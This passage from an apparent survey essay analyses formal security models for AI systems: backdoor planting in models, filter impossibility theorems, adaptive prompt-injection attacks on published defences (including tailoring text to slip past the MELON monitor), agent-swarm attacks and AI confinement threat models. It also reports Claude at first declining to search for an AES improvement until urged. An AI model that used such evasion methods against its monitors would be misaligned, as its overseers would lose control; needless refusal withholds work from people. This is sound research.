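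Villa and colleagues measure the attacker against a baseline called completeness. In the completeness game, an efficient algorithm B chooses the prompt and context without seeing the model. The system is p-complete if φ is 1 with probability at least p for every such B. The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p),

and the system is secure to within ε if no probabilistic polynomial-time attacker has an advantage above ε. Suppose p = 0.97 and ε = 0.01. The system then fails at most 3% of the time in the completeness game and at most 4% of the time under attack.

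Villa and colleagues let B be any efficient algorithm, including one that writes prompt injections, even though they present completeness as behaviour without an attacker. An attacker whose only flag is inject_infer can do nothing that B can't, so its advantage is never above zero, even against an agent that obeys every instruction it reads. The definition treats that agent as incomplete, with p near 0, rather than insecure, so a small ε is reassuring only if p is close to 1.

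Villa and colleagues also state that φ cannot be implemented, since no program can decide in general whether an answer is useful or harmless. So the game can't be run to settle whether an attack succeeded. Their two main results concern how different requirements relate to each other. Neither reduces an attack to a hard mathematical problem, as a proof for an encryption scheme would.

### Confidential training data

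One of these results is that keeping training data secret conflicts with learning from it. In the secrecy game, the attacker chooses n − 1 training items and two candidates for the last place. A coin toss decides which candidate goes in. After training, the attacker inspects the model and guesses which candidate was used. The attacker's advantage is its probability of guessing right minus 1/2.

Suppose no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. Villa and colleagues prove that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs is then right with probability at most 1/2 + nε:

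1. Take n correctly labelled pictures and swap the labels one at a time, until every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat".
2. Each swap changes one training item. If it changed the classifier's answers much, an attacker could tell from those answers which version of the item was in the corpus. A swap can therefore change the probability of a correct answer by at most 2ε, and all n swaps together by at most 2nε.
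3. The learning algorithm works equally well whatever the categories are called. If the classifier was right with probability p before the swaps, it now gives the swapped answer with probability p, and so is right with probability 1 − p.
4. The difference between p and 1 − p is at most 2nε, which gives p ≤ 1/2 + nε.

Cryptographers normally want ε to be negligible, which makes the classifier hardly more accurate than a coin toss. But the bound is very sensitive to ε. With a million pictures, it permits perfect accuracy once ε reaches one in two million. Villa and colleagues call the conflict fundamental, which seems a little strong because the proof only rules out cryptographic-strength secrecy for every training item at once. It doesn't rule out weaker guarantees that might be good enough.

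One recommendation is to protect only the data that needs it. A developer could leave confidential items out, train on them differently, or make φ reject any result that reveals them. All of these require someone to identify the confidential items, which is another classification problem.

### A creative part and a boring part

The other main result concerns systems built from two models. Suppose φ is 1 exactly when two simpler predicates are both 1: φ₁, which stands for harmlessness, and φ₂, which stands for helpfulness. A "creative" AIOracle proposes a result that should satisfy φ₂. A "boring" AIOracle reads the prompt and the proposed result, and only has to accept or reject the result according to φ₁. If it rejects the result, the user gets an empty result.

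Villa and colleagues show that if the two parts are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the whole is p-complete with p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, two parts that are each right 95% of the time give a system that is right at least 90% of the time. Similarly, the probability that an attacker defeats the system is at most the sum of the probabilities that the attacker defeats each part.

The proof is a sketch and seems to need another condition. Suppose the creative part produces a helpful but harmful answer, and the boring part correctly rejects it. Both parts have worked as intended, but the user gets nothing, so the system has failed unless φ allows an empty result.

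Still, the division is useful for comparing designs. Progent lets a language model update its own rules, and Villa and colleagues suggest having a separate boring part check each update. Conseca, another access-control system, uses a language model to write a policy for each task and ordinary software to enforce it. Villa and colleagues warn that a hijacked planner could predict the policy and propose actions that look harmless individually but do damage together.

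Their theorem starts from the assumption that a good boring part exists. Whether it does may depend on how much computation it can afford.

### Limits that help the defender

A restriction to polynomial time applies to the people who train, test and filter models as well as to attackers, so it can help either side.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) found a case where limiting the attacker's computing power helps the defender. Their attacker receives a correctly labelled example, may query the classifier, and may change up to b positions in the example. The attacker wins if the classifier then mislabels the changed example without flagging it as tampered with.

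Take any classifier with an ordinary error rate of α that an unlimited attacker can fool with a higher probability β. Garg and colleagues proved that there is a related task, and a classifier for it, with these properties:

- An efficient attacker wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, even if it may change a constant fraction of the input.
- An unlimited attacker wins with probability at least β, and needs far fewer changes.

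If α is 5% and β is 90%, the limit on computation reduces the attacker's success from at least 90% to about 5%. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist that are short enough to require exponentially hard one-way functions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers that must give every input one of two labels and can't flag any. An efficient attacker almost never succeeds against their example classifier, while an unlimited one succeeds about half the time, which makes the classifier's answers meaningless.

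They also proved that, conversely, if efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and an efficient program can generate the inputs, then one can generate logic puzzles that have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve. So this kind of robustness requires computationally hard problems, as encryption does.

Garg and colleagues made up the task for their proof, and they leave open whether anything similar holds for photographs. Two of the same researchers had earlier shown that limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't help in some settings. If the parts of an input are statistically independent, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of those parts.

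Their definition has the advantage that anyone who claims to have broken a classifier can demonstrate it by playing the game and winning, because both training and scoring are efficient. Villa and colleagues' game doesn't have this advantage because φ isn't computable.

### Limits that help the attacker

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered the computation the defender needs for training. They gave four possible reasons why every known classifier has adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not found the right method yet.

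"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" proves that classifiers can be vulnerable because finding a robust one takes too much computation. For a task constructed in the paper, an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier, and a modest amount of data is enough to determine a robust one. But any learning algorithm that uses only averages over the data needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that withstands even tiny changes. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumptions, but it doesn't cover methods such as comparing a new input with stored examples. In this case, limited computing power helps the attacker, because the defender lacks the computing power to find the robust classifier.

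*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that works only with a secret key. With the key, the company can make the model approve any application by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

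Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the bank may be unable to find out:

- If secure digital signatures exist, the company can put a backdoor into any classifier. No efficient algorithm that can only query the original and the altered version will find a single input on which they differ.
- For a training method called Random Fourier Features, the company can follow the method faithfully on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the result from an honest model, even with full access to the weights and the data. This assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard.

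A similar result holds for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to find a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. In all these cases, the limit on computing power applies to the bank, which helps the attacker.

This limits which classifiers the certificates in the previous section can cover. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers but allows a backdoor of the second kind. The backdoored version has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. An efficient certifier that never approves a non-robust classifier therefore cannot approve the robust one either, because approving only that one would distinguish the two. Networks built around a known Lipschitz constant can still be certified, so no backdoor in them can work within the certified radius.

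The limit can also hinder someone who plants a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned data. Training can install a trigger rule from labelled examples only if it can learn that rule efficiently, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process to recover an installed rule.

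Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depend on a secret key. When the key was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When it was hard, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and a careful attacker may leave very few. The result also does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the random numbers or the weights instead of the labels.

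### Filters

Many AI services put a filter in front of a model to reject dangerous prompts, or behind it to reject dangerous answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved five theorems about filters that have no access to the model's internals. Each gives conditions under which a model exists that the filter cannot make safe:

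| What the filter does | What kind of model defeats it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts, running much faster than the model | an untrusted model | time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rejects prompts, in any polynomial time | one that shares a secret key with the attacker | one-way functions exist |
| Rejects prompts, in any polynomial time | one with a public key that the attacker uses | public-key encryption exists |
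| Rejects answers, and may run longer than the model | an untrusted model whose harm nobody can measure directly | time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rewrites prompts within a permitted class of edits | an untrusted model | watermarks that survive those edits exist |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a chosen amount of computation to solve. In every row, the limit applies to the filter, so it helps the attacker.

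The result about fast prompt filters is the most relevant to current practice, because a filter normally uses much less computation than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as capable as the model would raise the question of how to align the filter. Villa and colleagues describe a milder form of the same imbalance in real models, which can often read encodings and rare languages that their safety training hardly covered.

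But these theorems only prove that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may behave in contrived ways. They reply that contrived flaws have mattered before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a weakness that had seemed to be only of theoretical interest. This is a fair warning about models from an untrusted supplier, but it is less relevant to a model that a developer has trained honestly and put behind its own filter.

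Villa and colleagues also object to the theorem about answers because its model gives harmful answers to innocent prompts, and so would already fail their completeness requirement. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves related bounds for safety tests, but the same reservation applies, that worst-case models need not resemble trained ones.

### Counting queries and operations

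Polynomial time is an odd limit for an attack on one particular language model. In cryptography, the attacker's running time is polynomial in the security parameter, but a deployed model has no such parameter. It has a fixed size and accepts prompts up to a fixed length. Even trying every possible prompt takes a fixed number of steps, however enormous, so a restriction to polynomial time doesn't exclude any attack. Villa and colleagues define security without specifying what the attacker's time should be polynomial in.

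A concrete budget avoids the problem. The claim would be that no attacker who makes at most q queries and performs at most t operations succeeds with probability above ε. Cryptographers already describe attacks on ciphers this way. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), earlier work on a version of the standard cipher AES shortened from 10 rounds to 7 assumed an attacker who could obtain the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts. That is about 4 × 10³¹ texts, far too many to obtain in practice.

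Budgets for attacks on language models are tiny by comparison. Villa and colleagues suggest measuring the probability p that an attack succeeds and estimating that it needs about 1/p prompts. An attack that works one time in a hundred would need around 100 prompts, if the attempts are independent. They also suggest counting the conversational turns, the running time and the work of preparing the prompt. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent attacks on classifiers is of the same order.

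These numbers measure the resources that known attacks use, so they show what is enough for an attacker but not what is necessary. None of the theorems above gives a minimum number of queries for breaking a real language model. The black_box flag also has no counter, so an AIOracle attacker with that flag can query as often as its running time allows.

A service can at least enforce a limit on queries by cutting off users who send too many. But an attacker can get around this limit by searching for a malicious prompt on an open model and sending only the finished prompt to the target. Villa and colleagues note that prompts found by automatic optimisation can transfer to models with a similar design. The search takes computing time, but the target's operator can't see or limit it.

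Cipher designers can also double the work of trying every key by adding one bit to the key, which adds almost no work for honest users. Nobody seems to have found a comparable setting for a language model that exponentially increases the computation an attack needs while leaving ordinary use nearly unchanged.

### A signature scheme that lost half its strength

Even in cryptography, a limit on the attacker's computing power is usually an estimate based on the best known algorithm. That estimate can change suddenly, as it did for HAWK in July 2026.

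HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a third-round candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's underlying lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find.

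For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. If each step took a billionth of a second, the time would fall from about 585 years to under five minutes. The search for the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave occasional guidance. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition, as Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

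HAWK still meets an asymptotic definition of security, because the new attack takes exponential time and larger keys remain impractical to break. But anyone who had chosen a key size from the old estimate would have had far less protection than they expected. Doubling the key size would restore the original level of security, though it would also remove much of what made the scheme attractive.

Anthropic used the same model on weakened versions of other ciphers. The model made the best attack on 7-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still far from practical. The improvement was much larger for LEA, a cipher for small devices. The previous best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts and 2⁸⁶ operations. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Neither attack affects the full version of its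 cipher.

On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength schemes in the harder tier (The Hacker News, 2026).

Judgements that nothing better exists can be unreliable, as the AES work also shows. Claude at first declined to look for an improvement because it considered AES too well studied, but it found one after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep trying. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

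### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. For decades nobody improved either exponent, and theorists adopted the hypotheses that nobody could. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, February 2026) still called the limit for 3SUM a long-standing barrier.

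Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who co-wrote that work, helped to remove the barrier eight months later. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved that 3SUM takes at most about n^1.9992 steps and APSP at most about n^2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean. The two researchers, who had tried similar approaches without success, simplified and extended the algorithm. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed in the same month.

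The hypotheses are false, but solving any real instance takes as much computation as before, so the practical effect is the opposite of HAWK's. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to halve the work. Even these figures ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

Several related hypotheses were also refuted, including one about finding k mutually connected points in a network where the weights of the connections between them add up to zero. Others have not been refuted, among them the hypothesis that 4SUM and its larger versions have no faster algorithms, and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis about logic puzzles. Researchers had some warning, because they already knew that 3SUM and APSP become much easier in certain more powerful models of computation. They know of nothing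 similar for the logic puzzles.

### Small margins

Small changes in an exponent matter most in fine-grained cryptography, where the attacker has only moderately more time than the honest users. If the users run for N steps, the scheme must resist attackers who run for up to N^c steps, for some fixed c above 1. In the earliest example, a key exchange by Ralph Merkle, an attacker needs about N² steps to break the scheme. If N is a billion, one computer running a billion steps per second would take about 30 years to break it, and 10,000 such computers would take a little over a day.

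*The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) identifies a key exchange based on the zero-weight network problem as the closest anyone had come to public-key encryption from such well-understood problems. The new algorithm doesn't obviously break that scheme, because it is only slightly faster. But any proof that assumed no such speedup was possible now needs a weaker assumption. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* had recommended building on a problem without this additive structure, and the basic version of that problem is among those that Alman and Vassilevska Williams's results do not affect.

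*Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) uses the difficulty of solving n linear equations in n unknowns. The honest user multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes about n² steps. The attacker must recover the vector, which takes about n^2.372 steps with the best published method. An unpublished OpenAI result claims an exponent of at most 9/4 for complex numbers, and a later preprint claims the same for every number system with division, including the finite ones this scheme uses. If that is right, the attacker's work for a million unknowns would fall from about 170 times the honest user's to about 32 times, ignoring constant factors.

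Assumptions like this can fail, so Couteau and colleagues prefer ones whose failure would at least be useful. A method that solved equations in nearly quadratic time would break their scheme but speed up much of scientific computing. It is hard to find a similar benefit in an attack on a language model, because a faster way to make one model misbehave doesn't solve any other problem people care about.

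For backdoors, a broken assumption can help the defender. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions is undetectable only if certain lattice problems are hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for these problems, the bank could use it to check the model it had bought for a backdoor. HAWK also relies on a lattice problem, but Anthropic's attack is specific to HAWK and doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

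## Leaving the attacker's methods open

Assumed limits on an attacker's computing power and lists of permitted operations can both turn out to be wrong, so some security researchers place no restriction on the attacker's algorithms. They describe the attacker's money, staff and access instead, or they attack the system themselves with the best methods they can find.

### Attackers described by their resources

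A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts operations that might steal weights into five categories of "operational capacity". The lowest is roughly the work of one capable person who spends several days and up to $1,000, with no existing access to the company. The highest is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable state institutions, with about 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades. RAND describes the categories as thresholds on a continuum rather than distinct groups.

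To work out what each category could do, RAND listed the routes a thief might take to the weights. It included a route if it found evidence that real attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in cases that were not public. Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each category, and RAND published rounded averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes.

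*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts this scheme to the know-how behind AI systems, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It lists 44 routes and matches five levels of protection to the five levels of attacker. It calls the framework "conditional rather than prescriptive" because the framework describes the protection a secret needs against a given attacker but leaves the organisation to decide which secrets are worth protecting.

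These categories are useful for deciding how much to spend on security. Protection from the most capable states may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, which would be a waste of money against a lone criminal. But attackers with the same budget can use different methods. The two thieves with stolen bank cards would fall into the same category, although one is much more likely to guess the PIN. The lists of routes cover methods, but only those that experts already know or expect.

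The attacks a given budget can buy also change, as they did when an AI model found the attack on HAWK for about $100,000. A category of attacker defined by dollars and staff can therefore become more dangerous while its definition stays the same.

The forum post *The Historical Teams Framework for Alignment Research* proposes describing an AI attacker as a team of people from history who cooperate perfectly and have all modern knowledge. It argues that AI safety researchers usually imagine an attacker with unlimited abilities, which makes gradual progress difficult. One of its example attackers is Napoleon, who escaped from exile on Elba but not from St Helena. The post infers from this that a first attempt to confine an AI will probably fail, but a second might work against the same attacker if people survive the first failure. Another example is the magician Harry Houdini, who could expose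 fraudulent mediums because he knew their tricks. To check an AI with Houdini's skills, the post suggests using a second one that thinks equally fast and isn't cooperating with the first.

The Houdini example at least leads to a design someone could build. Napoleon is less helpful, because two exiles are very little evidence and nobody knows what he would try against a computer network, so two engineers could agree to defend against him and still disagree about what to test.

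### Twelve defences under attack

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and adjusts until it works or the budget runs out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The tests in those papers typically used fixed collections of malicious texts, or general attack programs with small budgets.

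Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. Their attacks all repeat one loop: propose a text, score how close it came to working, keep the best candidates and try again. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods use the model's parameters to calculate which changes of wording should help. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
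- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, with the score as its reward.
- Search keeps a pool of texts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones.
- Human attackers write and revise the texts themselves.

On 80 cases from AgentDojo, the search could make up to 800 queries per case. The table compares it with a fixed attack from the benchmark:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
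|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have thought the model immune. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

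Defences that train the model on examples of attacks did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo according to its developers, but the search raised the rate to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other defences of this kind, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

Knowing how the defence works also helped the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. When Nasr and colleagues supplied one, the search found texts that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

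More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes to produce the human attacks. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it compares many people's attempts with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

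Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks on them would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent plans before it reads the malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues found that an adaptive attack on Progent, a monitor that works differently from these designs, did no better than a standard one.

Attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on a small model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The adaptive rate is still well below most of the rates that Nasr and colleagues reached.

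### A swarm of attacking agents

By autumn 2026, the best models resisted most known attacks. Fewer than 1% of attacks from a large public competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that prompt injection was still not solved.

Kurakin and colleagues' attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can test 20 texts on the target, for 320 queries in all. The agents see the best texts found so far and leave notes for each other. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the target call a harmless tool that has nothing to do with the user's request, such as one that records someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. The researchers chose harmless actions because a model that would otherwise obey a stranger's instructions might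 use its knowledge of security to refuse a harmful one.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed:

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
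| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The two attackers with 150 queries have the same access, knowledge of the target and number of attempts. They differ only in the model that writes the attacks, and so in the algorithm. A tester with only the weaker attacker would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resists every attack.

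Even the strongest attacker in this table used a fixed list of strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon in 35% of scenarios when the attacker's list was empty and never changed, but in only 5% when the attacker could add each successful strategy to the list. The 66% for Gemini 4 Argon may therefore be too high.

The figures exaggerate the danger in other ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attacks triggered a harmless tool call rather than a theft. In a separate test with those defences on, agents running on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases, with 25 queries per case.

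### What a failed attack shows

Nasr and colleagues admit that a test can't prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Passing a test may mean little. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the best defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack and then collapsed, so they would have passed a test of 200 rounds. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which is much better evidence but still covers only the attacks that someone tried.

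Results also depend on the choice of test cases. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that none of the attacks selected from old benchmark cases worked on a recent model, but 17.5% of newly generated attacks did. With MELON in place, 20% of the new attacks succeeded, so it gave no visible protection against them.

Attack methods are also improving quickly. *GPT-Red* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that attackers succeed more often when they have more computing power, whether they refine their attacks or make many separate attempts. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. On one safety model, the new algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time, and the old ones at most 50%. A fixed set of attack programs therefore goes out of date, much as a fixed set of malicious texts does.

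### NIST's proof

Tests can't establish that a defence is secure, but it might be possible to prove that no defence is. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every malicious prompt. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in a journal in May 2026. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

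Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy also blocks. A checker C(T, p) returns 1 if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that, for any checker, there is a truth T about the blocked prompts for which C(T, p) ≠ 1 whatever p is. The proof runs as follows:

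1. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many x in Γ.
2. Write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
3. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, and a constant amount for the rest of its code. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
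4. If the program ever output some x, then a program shorter than n bits would output x, and T would be false. The checker accepts only truths, so it never accepts a proof of T for any x.

The string x has no short description, as is usual for a long string of coin tosses, but the checker can't verify this. The lack of a short description has nothing to do with whether x is harmful, and the policy already blocks x because it belongs to Γ.

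The theorem doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some malicious prompts will evade any policy. Suppose a museum's chatbot answers ten fixed questions and blocks every other prompt. Γ is infinite and the theorem applies, but no prompt can get anything from the chatbot except the ten answers. To rule out secure chatbots, the theorem would need a condition on how useful they must be, and it has none. Step 2 also assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts, so the proof relies on a procedure that recognises every one of them.

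A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. Its proof has further gaps. If every blocked prompt has a short program, T is false for all of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker rejects T, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

The constant in step 3 also matters when prompts have a limited length, because it includes the code that recognises blocked prompts. Suppose this code is a filter with a billion parameters of 8 bits each, 8 billion bits in total. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters per token and 8 bits per character, has 32 million bits. The program in step 2 would then be far longer than any prompt, and the contradiction in step 4 would disappear.

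NIST draws three recommendations from the proof: search constantly for new malicious prompts, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The advice is sensible, but the proof hardly supports it. The theorem applies to the updated guardrails as much as to the old ones, so it gives no reason to update them. Vassilev gives a separate reason, which is that prompts that beat the old guardrails may fail against the new ones. NIST's stated goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, but the theorem doesn't account for resources. Kurakin and colleagues' results support the advice better. Against the same attacker, resistance was 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 66% for Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that developers can make attacks much harder without making them impossible.

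Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a more careful impossibility result about a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval.

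The gatekeeper can still approve only the programs it can show to be safe. It will then never admit an unsafe program, but it will refuse some safe ones, which makes it less useful, as with runtime monitors. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it.

### False restrictions

Researchers who leave the attacker's methods open can reply that assuming a limit real attackers don't obey is worse than assuming none. The proof that Backes and Schunter described gave people a reason to trust a protocol that a dishonest shop could break. The near-zero attack success rates first reported for the twelve defences were similarly misleading, because real attackers don't limit themselves to the texts in a benchmark. A statement that nobody broke a system in 320 attempts is a weaker claim and is harder to misread.

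This is a good argument against restrictions that nothing enforces, such as the norm ball, but it is weaker when the system itself enforces the restriction. For example, Nasr and colleagues knew, without running any of their attacks, that CaMeL would resist most of them, and they could not have been as confident from failed attacks alone, however many they ran.

A category of attacker also gives engineers nothing definite to verify. If an attack succeeds against a system described as "secure against a criminal gang", the designer can always say that the attacker must have belonged to a higher category. Dongol's fence theorem, by contrast, has conditions that they can check one at a time, such as whether the monitor withdraws every listed tool at the first untrusted read.

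Testing restricts the attacker too. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker could use any wording, but it consisted of 16 agents with 320 queries and the models available in November 2026. Real attackers aren't bound by those limits, and a better model could make the results obsolete. A resistance rate therefore means little without the attacking model, the number of queries and the date.

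## Can the attacker's possible messages be listed?

The 1983 proofs, unlike test results, cover every message the attacker could build. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that AI agents have no comparable formal model. Developing one would require a language for specifying agents' behavior, a model of what attackers can do, and theorems for combining proofs about separate components.

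The Dolev-Yao list of operations depends on four assumptions: there is only one way to build each message, honest users reply by fixed rules, a message can't change those rules, and the attacker either has a secret or doesn't. Each assumption has exceptions even in cryptography. Cryptographers can usually list the exceptions, but this is much harder when the target is a language model.

### Grouping texts by their effect

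In a free algebra, each message can be built in only one way, so an analyst can work backwards from a message to what its builder must have known. *On the Security of Multi-Party Ping-Pong Protocols* (Even and Goldreich, 1983) calls this the freeness assumption, meaning that two sequences of operators are equal only if the cancellation rules make them equal.

Some real cryptography violates the free algebra assumption. In a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, two users compute the same key in different ways, because (g^a)^b = (g^b)^a. Many protocols combine strings of bits with the exclusive-or operation, and applying it twice with the same string restores the original, so x ⊕ y ⊕ y = x. Analysts deal with such cases by adding the equations to the model, which takes work even though the equations are short and well known. *Trust a Few* (2026) keeps the free algebra and leaves Diffie-Hellman protocols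 out of its tests. Including them would require a procedure for handling the equations and a new proof of one of the paper's lemmas.

Text seems easier to list in principle, but there are too many possible texts to list in practice. A language model reads tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a given sequence of tokens can be built in only one way. The attacker's possible messages are all the sequences that fit into the model's input. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) puts the vocabularies of current models at between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens.

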